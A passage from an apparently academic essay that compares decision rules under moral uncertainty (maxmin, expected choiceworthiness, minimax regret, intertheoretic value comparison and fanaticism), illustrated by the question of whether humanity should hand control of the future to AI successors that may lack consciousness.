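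Another difference is that Jocelyn's and Kit's uncertainties cancel out, because one does well exactly when the other does badly. The successors' uncertainties don't, because none of the unfeeling successors has any wellbeing if the consciousness view is right, and nearly all of them do if the preference view is right. To rule out caution here, Bradley needs the part of his Pareto assumption that covers equal outcomes, which he considers the more doubtful part. Some versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, conflict with it. Someone could drop that part, treat each successor's prospects neutrally and still be ambiguity averse about the future as a whole, but Bradley doubts there is a good reason to treat individual prospects and the whole future differently.

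He also mentions a more modest response to ambiguity. His proof assumes that an evaluator can always rank two plans or judge them equally good. Without settled probabilities, perhaps she should sometimes suspend judgment. She could then say that neither keeping control nor handing it over is better, but she would still have to do one of them.

### Jabarian's two draws

Jabarian objects to Rowe and Voorhoeve with a case in which avoiding ambiguity makes a patient worse off. Ann needs two doses of medicine, and he models each dose as a ball drawn from an urn. The risky urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The ambiguous urn also holds 100 balls, but nobody knows how many are red. The doctor puts each ball back after drawing it, and Ann recovers if the two colours match.

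Drawing twice from the risky urn gives her a 1/2 chance of recovery. If a proportion p of the balls in the ambiguous urn are red, drawing twice from it gives her a chance of p² + (1 − p)². This is 1/2 when p is 0.5 and higher for any other mix. With 80 red balls it is 0.68. An uneven mix makes a match more likely whichever colour is more common, so not knowing the mix doesn't lower her chance of recovery.

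Jabarian also makes Ann's wellbeing after a cure depend on which urns the doctor uses. The last column counts her wellbeing as 0 if the treatment fails, although Jabarian says only that her life would be miserable.

| First urn | Second urn | Chance of a cure | Wellbeing if cured | Lowest expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Risky | 1/2 | 50 | 25 |
| Ambiguous | Risky | 1/2 | 60 | 30 |
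| Risky | Ambiguous | 1/2 | 80 | 40 |
| Ambiguous | Ambiguous | 1/2 to 1 | 80 | 40 |

Jabarian argues that Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory steers the doctor away from the ambiguous urn, although using it twice is the best plan. He suspects that any model of decision-making under ambiguity would do the same. But maxmin does not when the doctor applies it to whole plans, because using the ambiguous urn twice ties for the highest minimum expected value.

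The problem returns if the doctor chooses one draw at a time. Suppose the first ball comes from the ambiguous urn and is red. The urn may contain only one red ball, so a second draw from it could have as little as a 1/100 chance of matching, with an expected wellbeing of 0.8. Switching to the risky urn guarantees 30, so under maxmin the doctor switches. Switching after either colour lowers the plan's guaranteed value from 40 to 30.

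Moral choices have a similar structure, because the axiology that is right today will still be right next year. Suppose a government is considering two laws about AI. One is worth +3 on the consciousness view and −1 on the preference view, and the other is the reverse. If the values can be added, passing both is worth +2 whichever view is right. But a government that considers each law separately under the worst-theory rule will reject both. It should evaluate the laws together, which is harder when some of the decisions are years away.

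Jabarian also asks whose attitude to uncertainty should count. If Ann is willing to accept unknown odds for a better life, he sees no good reason for a doctor to impose caution on her. With AI succession, though, some people would presumably accept the odds and others wouldn't, and the same decision would apply to both groups.

### Counting caution twice

Some moral theories already include an attitude to risk. Suppose you are certain of a consciousness-based theory that takes the square root of each outcome's value before averaging. This makes avoiding bad outcomes matter more than reaching very good ones. A conscious successor civilisation worth 100 then counts as 10, an unconscious one still counts as 0, and a safe human future worth 10 counts as about 3.2. The table compares handing over and keeping control under this theory and under an otherwise identical risk-neutral one.

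| Theory | Probability of consciousness is 0.4 | Probability is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about risk | 40 against 10: hand over | at least 20 against 10: hand over |
| Averse to risk | 4 against 3.2: hand over | as low as 2 against 3.2: keep control |

Neither the theory's risk aversion nor maxmin alone is enough to keep humans in control, but together they are. Combining them isn't necessarily a mistake. The theory's risk aversion would apply even if you knew the odds, while maxmin is a response to not knowing them, and you could reasonably object to both the risk and the unknown odds.

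Applying maxmin to uncertainty about facts double counts ambiguity if the moral theory already penalises unknown odds. For example, a theory might hold that staking humanity's future on unknown probabilities is wrong, and so give handing over to AI a lower score. If you then also take the minimum over the probabilities that AI is conscious, you penalise the option twice for the same ignorance. You can avoid this by letting each theory handle uncertainty about facts in its own way and using maxmin only for your credences in theories.

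Many moral theories have no worked-out way of handling factual uncertainty. Van de Poel asks what a Kantian should conclude if an action has a 1% chance of using someone as a means to an end, and traditional Kantian ethics has no clear answer. He questions the usual assumption that each theory can rank the options under factual uncertainty before anyone considers moral uncertainty. If a theory doesn't specify an attitude to risk, you can supply one without counting anything twice, but the resulting ranking is partly your own.

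MacAskill and Ord warn about a different kind of double counting. Some critics object that MEC is too demanding, because even a small credence in a strict theory could oblige you to give away much of your income. MacAskill and Ord reply that if demandingness counts against a moral theory, it should lower your credence in that theory, and using it again as an objection to the decision rule would count it twice. Similarly, if you think a pro-succession theory is reckless, you should have less credence in it, but you shouldn't also treat its recklessness as a reason to adopt maxmin. This argument doesn't apply to people who adopt maxmin because they can't settle on a credence.

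### The long run and the single choice

A well-known argument for maximising expected value is that it produces better results in the long run. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* develops a careful version of this argument for uncertainty about facts. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Another is certain to save 400. Many people prefer the certain response, although the risky one saves 500 on average.

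Now suppose health agencies face this choice 100 times, with independent results. The risky response does worse overall only if it succeeds fewer than 40 times, and the chance of that is under 2%. The expected total advantage of the risky response grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the typical spread of results grows only with the square root of that number. Zhao concludes that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer always taking the risky response to always taking the safe one. The decisions don't have to be identical, but they must be independent, and no single decision can have stakes that far outweigh the rest.

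Zhao gets from the series to a single decision by arguing that you should choose the best long-term plan and stick to it. Someone who prefers the plan of always maximising expected value but makes an exception every time will end up following a plan she likes less. He makes a similar argument about rules for everyone to follow. If each agency made the safe choice because its own decision was a one-off, all of them would strongly dislike the overall result.

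Zhao's argument gives little support to maximising expected value in a choice about AI succession. If handing over is irreversible and decides the whole future, its stakes far exceed those of everything else we will ever decide, so later successes can't make up for a failure. Zhao concedes that his argument doesn't apply to such cases.

He also says that it can't be extended to moral uncertainty, because the true moral theory is the same on every occasion. He gives the example of a bet that wins $200 or loses $100 on a coin toss. If you make 100 such bets with separate tosses, the chance of losing money overall is less than one in a thousand. But if a single toss decides all 100, you have a 50% chance of winning $20,000 and a 50% chance of losing $10,000, which is the original gamble at 100 times the stakes. Relying on the same axiology for 100 decisions is like using that single toss. Even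 if many civilisations across the universe faced the same choice about succession, a mistaken axiology would mislead every one that relied on it.

Repetition doesn't remove ambiguity about facts either. Suppose you make 300 bets on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in an unknown mix, and each ball is returned after it is drawn. Betting on red will win about 100 times. Betting on black could win anywhere from 0 to about 200 times, depending on the mix. The luck of individual draws averages out, but you still don't know the mix, so a cautious person has the same reason to prefer red as in a single bet.

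Succession could also happen through thousands of small decisions, but a mistake in one would probably recur in the others, because they would all depend on the same axiology and on many of the same facts about AI consciousness. These decisions therefore probably wouldn't form the kind of long series that Zhao needs.

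## Can the theories' values be put on one scale?

The main table assumes that all three views measure value on the same scale. Other ways of converting their values to a common scale would fit the views equally well, and some would change what MEC or maxmin recommends. The two rules are also sensitive to different changes in the conversion, so you might be able to make the comparisons needed for one but not those needed for the other.

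### Units and levels

The numbers that represent a moral theory are often like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which describe the same temperatures with different degree sizes and zero points. You can multiply all the theory's numbers by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, and they will represent the theory just as well. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define two ways in which such theories might be comparable.

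Theories are unit-comparable if you can compare differences in value across them. In the main table, handing over gains 90 on the preference view and loses 10 on the consciousness view, so the gain is nine times the loss. Theories are level-comparable if you can compare an option's value on one theory with an option's value on another. For example, human control on the preference view (10) is better than handing over on the consciousness view (0).

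You can have comparable units without comparable levels, or the reverse. If two towns' thermometers have degrees of the same size but unknown zeros, you can tell which town warmed up more but not which is hotter. If you can only feel which town is hotter, you can compare levels but not units.

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to combine the interests of different people. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way around Arrow's result is to use richer information about wellbeing, including comparisons between people. Amartya Sen and others worked out what information each rule requires. They tested whether a rule's ranking stays the same when the wellbeing numbers are replaced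 with others that carry the same information, as it should.

Adding up wellbeing requires comparable units. If a policy gives Ann 5 points and takes 3 from Bob, the total rises by 2 wherever they started. Helping the worst-off person requires comparable levels, because you need to know who is worst off, but not by how much.

The same reasoning applies when theories take the place of people. Suppose you multiply every theory's scores by the same positive number k and add a constant d(T), which can be different for each theory T. An option's expected choiceworthiness becomes

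**Σ c(T) × (k × CW(A, T) + d(T)) = k × EC(A) + Σ c(T) × d(T)**

The last term is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking. MEC therefore requires comparable units but doesn't require the theories to share a zero point. The worst-theory rule requires comparable levels. Its ranking stays the same under any change that preserves the order of all the scores across all the theories.

MacAskill and colleagues leave level comparability aside to keep their book manageable, and they always use "comparability" to mean comparability of units. That makes sense for defenders of MEC, but even if they fully established that units are comparable, maxmin over theories could still lack the level comparisons it needs.

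### Changing the numbers in the main table

The table below applies two changes to the original scores, with scores listed in the order consciousness, preference, complexity. It also includes minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a theory is how far its score falls below that of the theory's best option.

| Change | Keep control | Hand over | MEC | Worst theory | Minimax regret |
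|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 100, 50 | Hand over | Keep | Hand over |
| Subtract 100 from the preference scores | 10, −90, 10 | 0, 0, 50 | Hand over | Hand over | Hand over |
| Multiply the consciousness scores by 20 | 200, 10, 10 | 0, 100, 50 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Subtracting 100 does not change MEC's verdict. The averages fall to about −23.3 for keeping control and 16.7 for handing over, but the gap between them is still 40. The worst-theory rule switches to handing over, because the lowest score for human control is now −90. Minimax regret gives the same verdict as before, since the largest regrets are still 90 for keeping control and 10 for handing over.

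Multiplying the consciousness scores by 20 reverses MEC's ranking, with human control now scoring 73.3 and handing over scoring 50. Any multiplier above 13 reverses this ranking. Under MEC, multiplying by 20 has the same effect as raising your credence in the consciousness view from a third to about 0.91. Minimax regret's ranking also reverses, because handing over now has a regret of 200.

The worst-theory rule still favours human control over a full handover, but only because a full handover scores 0 on the consciousness view, and multiplying by 20 leaves that score at 0. An equal split between humans and successors originally scored 5, 55 and 30. After the multiplication it scores 100, 55 and 30, so its lowest score is 30 and it beats human control. It wins once the multiplier exceeds 2. Multiplying one theory's scores can therefore change which option the worst-theory rule favours too.

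The worst-theory rule doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If we take the original scores for the two undivided options and replace the 100 with 12 and the 50 with 11, all the scores stay in the same order, and the rule still favours human control. Under MEC, however, the average for handing over drops to about 7.7, and human control now wins.

If you could compare only levels of value across theories, you might still hope for a less pessimistic rule than judging each option by its worst theory. MacAskill and colleagues report that Christian Tarsney and Ron Aboodi have studied this situation and defend stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. With equal credences, human control is certain to reach a level of 10, while handing over has only a two-thirds chance.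 But handing over also has a two-thirds chance of reaching 50, which human control can't reach. Neither option dominates, so this principle doesn't settle the choice.

The credal version of maxmin, which ranks options by their lowest average over a set of credences, needs both kinds of comparison. Suppose your credence in the consciousness view could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and you split the rest equally. On the original scores, you keep control, because the lowest average for handing over is only 7.5. After you subtract 100 from the preference scores, the lowest averages are −25 for keeping control and 2.5 for handing over, so you hand over. The constant no longer cancels out because the two options reach their lowest averages at different credences in the preference view, so subtracting it lowers those averages by different amounts.

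Changing the units can also reverse the choice under this rule. With credences from 0.2 to 0.6, you originally hand over, but if you multiply the consciousness scores by 20, the lowest averages are 48 for human control and 30 for handing over, so you keep human control. The credal version seemed the more reasonable form of maxmin, but it also relies more on comparing values across theories.

### Is there a natural zero?

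A defender of the worst-theory rule could object that subtracting 100 is illegitimate. Some scales, like weight, have a zero that nobody chose, and an axiology might have one too. An empty universe contains nothing good or bad on any of the three views, so it seems natural to score it 0 on all of them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) similarly assign extinction a value of 0 on each view they consider.

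This is a good reply, because accepting the shifted numbers would mean believing that a flourishing human future, if the preference view is right, is worse than an empty universe, if the consciousness view is right. That sounds absurd. If the views share a zero, human control beats a full handover under the worst-theory rule, whatever positive number you multiply each view's scores by, because human control scores above zero on all three views and a full handover scores zero or below on at least one.

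However, the shared zero is an extra assumption. The consciousness view ranks futures by their experiences, but that ranking doesn't determine how the value it gives an empty universe compares with the value another view gives it. Someone who thinks the loss of humanity would be terrible in itself might also put an empty universe far below zero. Even with a shared zero, whether dividing the future is better than keeping control depends on whether the multiplier is above 2.

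### Equalising the range or the variance

Some philosophers try to set the scale without looking at what the theories value. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. This fixes only the units. To get levels as well, you could score each theory's best option 1 and its worst option 0:

| Option | Consciousness view | Preference view | Complexity view | Lowest | Average |
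|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Hand over | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

MEC still favours handing over, but the worst-theory rule now favours the split. The worst-theory rule agrees with minimax regret here because, when every theory's best option scores 1, an option's regret under each theory is 1 minus its score.

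This apparent argument for dividing the future comes almost entirely from the choice of scale. If there are two undivided options and each is the worst on some theory, both have a lowest score of 0. Provided values add up, an equal split always gets 0.5, whatever the original stakes were (here, 10 on the consciousness view and 90 on the preference view). Bargaining between the views might give a better reason to divide.

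Giving every theory's worst option a score of 0 also implies that these options are equally bad. The worst option is a universe without feeling on the consciousness view, and a flourishing human future with fewer satisfied desires than the alternative on the preference view. Few people would consider those equally bad.

The scale also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose you could also create successors in constant agony. They would score −990 on the consciousness view but 50 on each of the others, because they would still achieve many of their goals. The range on the consciousness view would grow from 10 to 1,000, so the score for handing over to the unfeeling successors would rise from 0 to 0.99 on that view. Each option's lowest score across the views would then be 0 for human control, 0.5 for the split and 0.99 for handing over, so the case for dividing becomes a case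 for handing over.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resetting the scale for each decision can also produce a result that is worse on every theory. Suppose there are three laws about AI, each worth −10 on one of three views and +1 on the other two, with a different view losing each time. If you have equal credence in the views and equalise their ranges for every vote, you pass all three laws, because each is an improvement on views that together have two thirds of your credence. The total is then −8 on every view, whereas rejecting all three would have given 0.

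You could avoid this by equalising the range once, over all conceivable options. Andrew Sepielli described this version without endorsing it. It fails for theories that put no limit on how good or bad things can get, including most versions of total utilitarianism.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose equalising the variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Unlike the range, it can be finite for a theory with no highest or lowest value. But the Encyclopedia points out that there are infinitely many possible options, so you need some way of weighting them to calculate a variance, and there may be no principled way to do that.

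The weighting matters a lot for the consciousness view. Suppose a possible future is worth 10 if it contains consciousness and 0 if it doesn't. If half of all possible futures contain consciousness, the standard deviation is 5, so the difference between a future with consciousness and one without it is 2 standard deviations. If only one in a hundred does, the standard deviation is about 1, and the same difference is about 10 standard deviations. The consciousness view therefore counts for about five times as much in the second case, even though you haven't changed your mind about what consciousness is worth.

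Equalising the variance lets us compare differences in value across theories, but not levels of value. To use it with maxmin, you would also have to assume that an average possible future is equally good on every theory, which is hard to believe if almost all possible futures are worthless on one of them. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, also argues that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that has worse expected value than the opposite choices on every theory you have any credence in.

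### Common ground

A more natural approach is to look for something that both theories value. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is certain that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is too. A hedon is a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty worth one hedon if beauty has value. If p is her credence that only pleasure matters, she can value an option O as

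**EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)**

Suppose she can produce either 10 hedons, or 6 hedons and 10 aesthetons. If p is 0.5, the second option is worth 11 and she should choose it. If p is 0.7, it is worth 9 and she should choose the first. The calculation makes sense because she is certain of a hedon's value and can use it as a fixed point.

Clara's theories also share levels. They give the same total value to any outcome without beauty, so you can compare the value of whole outcomes across them.

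The consciousness and preference views have less in common. Still, the life of a happy person who gets what she wants is good on both views, and it may be equally good. You could use her life to set a common unit, and if you also assume that an empty universe is worth the same on both views, you can compare levels of value as well as differences. That would justify giving human control the same score on these two views, as the main table does. The complexity view would need a separate argument.

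But the two views value her life for different reasons, one for her happiness and the other for her satisfied desires, so the result depends on whose life you use. Suppose Ada has 50 units of happiness and 50 satisfied desires, while Ben has 20 units of happiness and 100 satisfied desires. If the views agree about the value of Ada's life, a unit of happiness is worth one satisfied desire. If they agree about the value of Ben's, it is worth five.

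Using Ben instead of Ada therefore multiplies the consciousness scores by five relative to the preference scores. If the complexity scores stay as they are, MEC still favours handing over, because five is well below 13. But the worst-theory rule switches from human control to an equal split, whose lowest score rises from 5 to 25. Here the worst-theory rule is more sensitive than MEC to the choice of unit, which may be surprising for a rule based on levels.

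Sepielli's earlier version of the common-ground approach has the same weakness. He proposed finding options for which two theories agree on the ratios between differences in value, then treating each difference as the same size in both theories. MacAskill objected that different sets of options can produce inconsistent scales, and Sepielli gave up the proposal.

Tarsney suggests a way to connect theories that share no values. If you have some credence in a third theory that values both pleasure and knowledge, its exchange rate between the two lets you compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge. Similarly, if you have some credence that experience and satisfied desires both matter, you could use the exchange rate between them to connect the consciousness and preference views. This works only if all the mixed theories you take seriously have the same rate,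 and people who accept mixed theories rarely agree on the rate.

The method can also fail when a theory's content is tied to a view about what morality is. Clara might think that pleasure has objective value, but that if she is wrong, morality is only the pursuit of whatever we happen to care about, including pleasure and beauty. Pleasure matters in both cases, but she has no obvious reason to think that a unit of it matters equally in each.

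Tarsney argues that comparisons are possible in some cases, so their impossibility in others isn't a reason to reject all hedging. He doesn't claim to have solved the general problem. Rough comparisons can help too. In his example, Simone is unsure whether benefits to badly off people count the same as benefits to others or twice as much. She may not know whether the second theory gives extra weight to the badly off or less weight to everyone else, but she can tell that it values a benefit to the badly off between one and two times as much as the first theory does. That range will settle many of her decisions.

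### A universal scale, or one we construct

Perhaps all moral theories already use the same scale. MacAskill compares choiceworthiness to electric charge, which is a real property that objects have in different amounts, whatever units physicists choose. If choiceworthiness is like this, theories disagree about how much of it an option has, and the shared scale would let us compare levels as well as units across theories.

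The Encyclopedia raises a good objection. The consciousness view and a version of it with all the scores multiplied by 20 rank every option and every gamble identically, so no moral argument about cases could favour one over the other. If the scale is real, they are still rival theories, and you need a credence in each. If you split your credence evenly between them, the average multiplier is 10.5 and MEC favours handing over. If you give the amplified version 70% of that credence, the multiplier is 14.3 and MEC favours human control. It is hard to see what could justify either split.

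Stefan Riedener's constructivist account avoids mysterious facts of this kind. On his view, comparisons between theories result from ideally reasonable deliberation about what a morally uncertain person ought to do, and don't exist independently of such people. Jacob Ross had earlier suggested a similar approach, starting from choices that seem rational and working back to the comparisons they imply.

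For example, suppose that after careful thought you judge keeping control and handing over to be equally reasonable for someone with a credence of 0.8 in the consciousness view and 0.1 in each of the others. If m is the multiplier on the consciousness view, then under MEC keeping control is worth 8m + 2 and handing over is worth 15. These are equal when m is about 1.6, so your judgment implies a multiplier of about 1.6.

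Tarsney objects that Ross's method doesn't explain why the comparison holds. Maxmin faces a further difficulty because it requires comparing levels, and judgments that fit MEC reveal only units. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores would leave those judgments unchanged. To work out levels, you would have to start from judgments that fit maxmin. Someone who already finds maxmin's verdicts reasonable could do this, but the resulting levels couldn't help her decide whether to adopt maxmin.

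### Imprecise comparisons

There may be no exact exchange rate between the theories' values. Jennifer Carr develops this idea in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* by allowing a theory's valuation of an option to be a range, just as Chile's latitude is a range. Her method also covers precise theories that are only roughly comparable. It represents the relation between them with a set of possible scales, then applies a rule designed for such sets.

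Suppose the multiplier on the consciousness view could be anything from 1 to 20. One rule that Carr considers permits any option that is best under at least one multiplier in that range. Handing over control is best below 13 and keeping it is best above 13, so the rule permits both. That is a reasonable response to such a vague comparison, but it doesn't help you choose.

Applying maxmin to the set of scales gives a definite answer. With equal credences, keeping control is worth between 10 and 73.3, depending on the scale, while handing over is worth 50 on every scale. Maxmin therefore favors handing over, because its minimum value is higher.

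But you could describe the same uncertainty by holding the consciousness scores fixed and dividing the other two views' scores by anything from 1 to 20. Both options have their lowest value at 20, where keeping control is worth about 3.7 and handing over 2.5, so under maxmin you now keep control. Carr doesn't discuss this example, but it is a serious problem for using maxmin with imprecise comparisons. The verdict depends on which view's scores you hold fixed, even though your information about the exchange rate is the same.

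Carr focuses on the related problem of how to combine two theories that are each imprecise. In her example, an agent is evenly split between two theories, each with two acceptable sets of numbers. To average them, the agent has to pair each set from one theory with a set from the other. One pairing gives act A expected values of 4.5 and 0 and act B values of 1 and 2, so maxmin favours B. The other gives A values of 2.5 and 2 and B a value of 1.5 both times, so maxmin favours A. Nothing about morality seems to determine which pairing is right.

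Carr shows that including every possible pairing loses information. Two theories might agree completely about the value of self-realisation, however vague that value is, while only one of them also values happiness. An act that produces both must then be better on the theory that values both than on the other. Including every pairing allows combinations in which it is worse.

She prefers to divide your credence among claims about the options themselves rather than among complete theories. For AI succession, you might ask how likely it is that handing over would be acceptable but not praiseworthy, and how likely it is that it would be monstrous. Because you define these possibilities in relation to each other, they come with levels as well as rough units. This is the most promising approach for maxmin, but it assumes that you can already place handing over on a single moral scale under each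 possibility. If you can't tell whether the consciousness view would make an unfeeling future a mild disappointment or a monstrous loss, you still have the original problem.

### Bounded and unbounded futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay shows how much these choices can matter for the long-term future. They consider three utilitarian views. On the first, value has no upper or lower limit, so a civilisation that uses twice the resources equally well is worth twice as much. On the second, value has both limits. On the third, it has an upper limit but no lower one.

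They score four futures on each view, setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. "Common-sense utopia" is a world of about a hundred billion free and very happy people who live mostly in our solar system.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
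| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

With equal credence in the three views, common-sense utopia has an average value of about 0.53. But Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this scale arbitrary, since assigning 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future on every view assumes that the difference in value between them is the same on each.

They have a strong argument against it. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, that makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. If that future is still scored 1, then an action of fixed size, such as saving a life, counts for less than a billionth of what it did before. It would be absurd to almost ignore a moral view because the universe turned out to be larger than we thought.

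They find variance normalisation more plausible, and also suggest comparing the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above seem to agree about how bad suffering is, since neither limits how bad things can get. The two bounded views seem to agree about how good a good future is. You can therefore use the view bounded only above to compare the other two.

In the table, the worst future is −10,000 on the view bounded only above and −1 on the unbounded view. Multiplying all the unbounded scores by 10,000 makes these equal. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and still 1 on the other two.

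Moorhouse and MacAskill test the scales on two policies. The cautious policy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible one. The results in the next table use their illustrative scores, with the near-best future scored as the best feasible future and the terrible future as the worst feasible one.

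| Scale | Policy | Average value | Lowest value on any view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future equal on all views | Cautious | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| | Ambitious | −333 | −999 |
| Pairwise comparison | Cautious | 167 | 0.77 |
| | Ambitious | 1,667 | −999 |

MEC favours caution on the first scale and ambition on the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill report the same reversal, and find the two policies nearly equal when they equalise the variance. They don't draw strong conclusions, but they think the most plausible scales make the difference in value between extinction and the best future larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. The unbounded view would then have the most influence on the average in choices between futures that are all better than extinction.

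They mention one way to resist this. If you didn't know what the universe was like, the unbounded view would give you reason to care most about universes where you could create even more value than in this one. If you let that view count for more in those universes, it should count for very little in this one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't apply maxmin, the worst-theory rule, but the last column shows that it favours caution on both scales. The cautious policy is better than extinction on every view, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction on one of them, so rescaling the views' scores can't change this result as long as extinction stays at 0.

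Extinction would be harder to use as a fixed point in a decision about AI succession. Forethought defines it as the end of humanity without a morally valuable successor, so replacement by unfeeling AI systems would count as extinction on the consciousness view but not on the preference view. An empty universe is a safer shared zero, because you can identify one without first deciding whose lives have value.

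## Does worst-case reasoning let the most demanding or most human-centred theory decide?

If you judge each option by the theory that rates it lowest, a single extreme theory can settle every decision, even if you are almost certain that it is false. That theory doesn't have to be human-centred or demanding, although with AI succession the obvious candidates are the most human-centred theory on the list and the one that demands the biggest sacrifice.

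### How one theory takes over

Suppose every option scores lower under theory G than any option does under any other theory. In symbols, CW(A, G) < CW(B, T) for all options A and B and every theory T other than G.

Now take any option A. Its score on G is lower than its score on each of the other theories, so its lowest score is the one on G:

**W(A) = CW(A, G)**

The same is true of every option, so the worst-theory rule ranks the options exactly as G does. The other theories don't affect the ranking, and neither does your credence in G, which the proof doesn't use.

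For example, suppose that on G any large civilisation is a disaster, whoever runs it. Human control scores −1,000 and handing over to the unfeeling successors scores −1,001. As before, human control scores 10 on both the preference and complexity views, while handing over scores 100 and 50 respectively. Under the worst-theory rule, you keep human control. You gain one point on G, a theory you may consider absurd, but give up 90 points on the preference view and 40 on the complexity view.

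G determines the worst-case choice because its scores are low, not because much is at stake if it is true. MEC depends instead on the gap between a theory's scores for the two options. If your credence in G is 0.001 and you split the rest equally between the other two views, handing over has an expected score of about 73.9 and human control about 9.0, so G has almost no influence.

### A credence of one in a thousand

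We now replace G with a human-centred view on which human control is worth 10 and handing over is worth −1,000. You have a credence of 0.001 in this view and split the rest equally between the preference and complexity views. We leave out the consciousness view for now because, with it, the worst-theory rule would favour human control even without the human-centred view.

| Option | Preference (0.4995) | Complexity (0.4995) | Human-centred (0.001) | Lowest value | MEC |
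|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand over | 100 | 50 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 73.9 |
| Equal split | 55 | 30 | −495 | −495 | 42.0 |

The worst-theory rule forbids handing over, while MEC favours it by a wide margin. This human-centred view is less pessimistic than G, since it gives human control the same score as the other views do. It still determines the rule's whole ranking, because no option scores lower on another view.

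If you leave out the human-centred view, the lowest score for handing over is 50, and you would hand over. If you include it, you keep control whenever handing over scores below 10 on that view, whether the score is 9 or −1,000. Your credence in the view makes no difference, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Under MEC, the decision depends on both your credence in the human-centred view and the score that view gives to handing over. At a score of −1,000, you would keep control only if your credence were above about 6%. At a credence of 0.001, you would keep control only if the score were below about −65,000. If the score is −1,000,000 at that same credence, the average for handing over falls to about −925, and MEC rules it out too.

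It can be sensible to let a one-in-a-thousand possibility decide. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years. A device to deflect it costs a million dollars and must be built now. Obviously we should build it, although there is a 99.9% chance of wasting the money. MEC treats the human-centred view in the same way, but at −1,000 the possible loss is too small, given its probability, for that view to decide.

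The credal version of maxmin, which takes the lowest average over a set of credences, falls between the two. If your credence in the human-centred view ranges from 0 to 0.03, the lowest average for handing over is about 43, so you hand over. If the range extends to 0.1, the lowest average is −32.5 and you keep control. Under this rule, a theory needs a credence that you take seriously to decide the outcome, but if it scored handing over at −1,000,000, a credence of about 1 in 15,000 at the top of the range would be enough.

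### Fanaticism under both rules

Philosophers call it fanaticism when an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough stake decides a choice. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally for moral theories. A decision rule is "k-fanatical" if, for any list of theories and any set of options, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k so that the combined list gives the same ranking as the added theories alone, and a different ranking from the original theories. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager.

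Under this definition, a theory can sometimes decide the outcome without this counting as fanaticism. If two theories have equal credence and favour opposite options equally strongly, a third theory with a credence of 1% can reasonably break the tie. Fanaticism requires that a takeover be possible whatever the original theories are.

Szabo and colleagues prove that both MEC and the worst-theory rule are Pascalian. For MEC, they add a theory and divide its scores by its credence. A theory with a credence of 0.001 therefore gets scores 1,000 times as large, and the credence cancels out when MEC multiplies the scores by it. They then space the scores far enough apart to outweigh every difference between the original averages.

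For the worst-theory rule, the printed proof adds a theory whose scores are all lower than the existing ones, as with G, but it puts the wrong option last. It should instead put the previously best option last, so that the ranking is sure to change. The error is easy to correct, and the theorem still holds.

Their example of a firefighting robot shows how the two kinds of fanaticism differ. The robot can enter a room on the left, where it can expect to save two people, or one on the right, where it can save one person in plain view. It has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores left −1 and right −2, and 0.01 in a deontological theory, based on an absolute duty to rescue people in immediate danger, that scores left −10,000 and right −1,000. The robot chooses the right-hand room under either rule.

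Suppose the deontological scores are instead +1,000 for left and +2,000 for right. The worst-theory rule now favours left, because the utilitarian scores are now the lowest, but MEC still favours right, by about 18 to 9. Szabo and colleagues conclude that high-stakes theories sway the worst-theory rule only if they are pessimistic. So a successionist who thinks a universe of AI systems would be worth a billion points can sway MEC but not the worst-theory rule.

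They object to fanaticism partly because it lets some theories act as "dictators or oligarchs", which defeats the democratic purpose of considering several. Sepielli points out, in a related debate, that moral theories aren't the kind of thing we can treat fairly or unfairly. That seems right for one person making up her own mind. Her better complaint against the worst-theory rule is that it discards her judgement about which theories are likely to be true. But a public decision involves the people who hold the theories, and we can treat those people unfairly.

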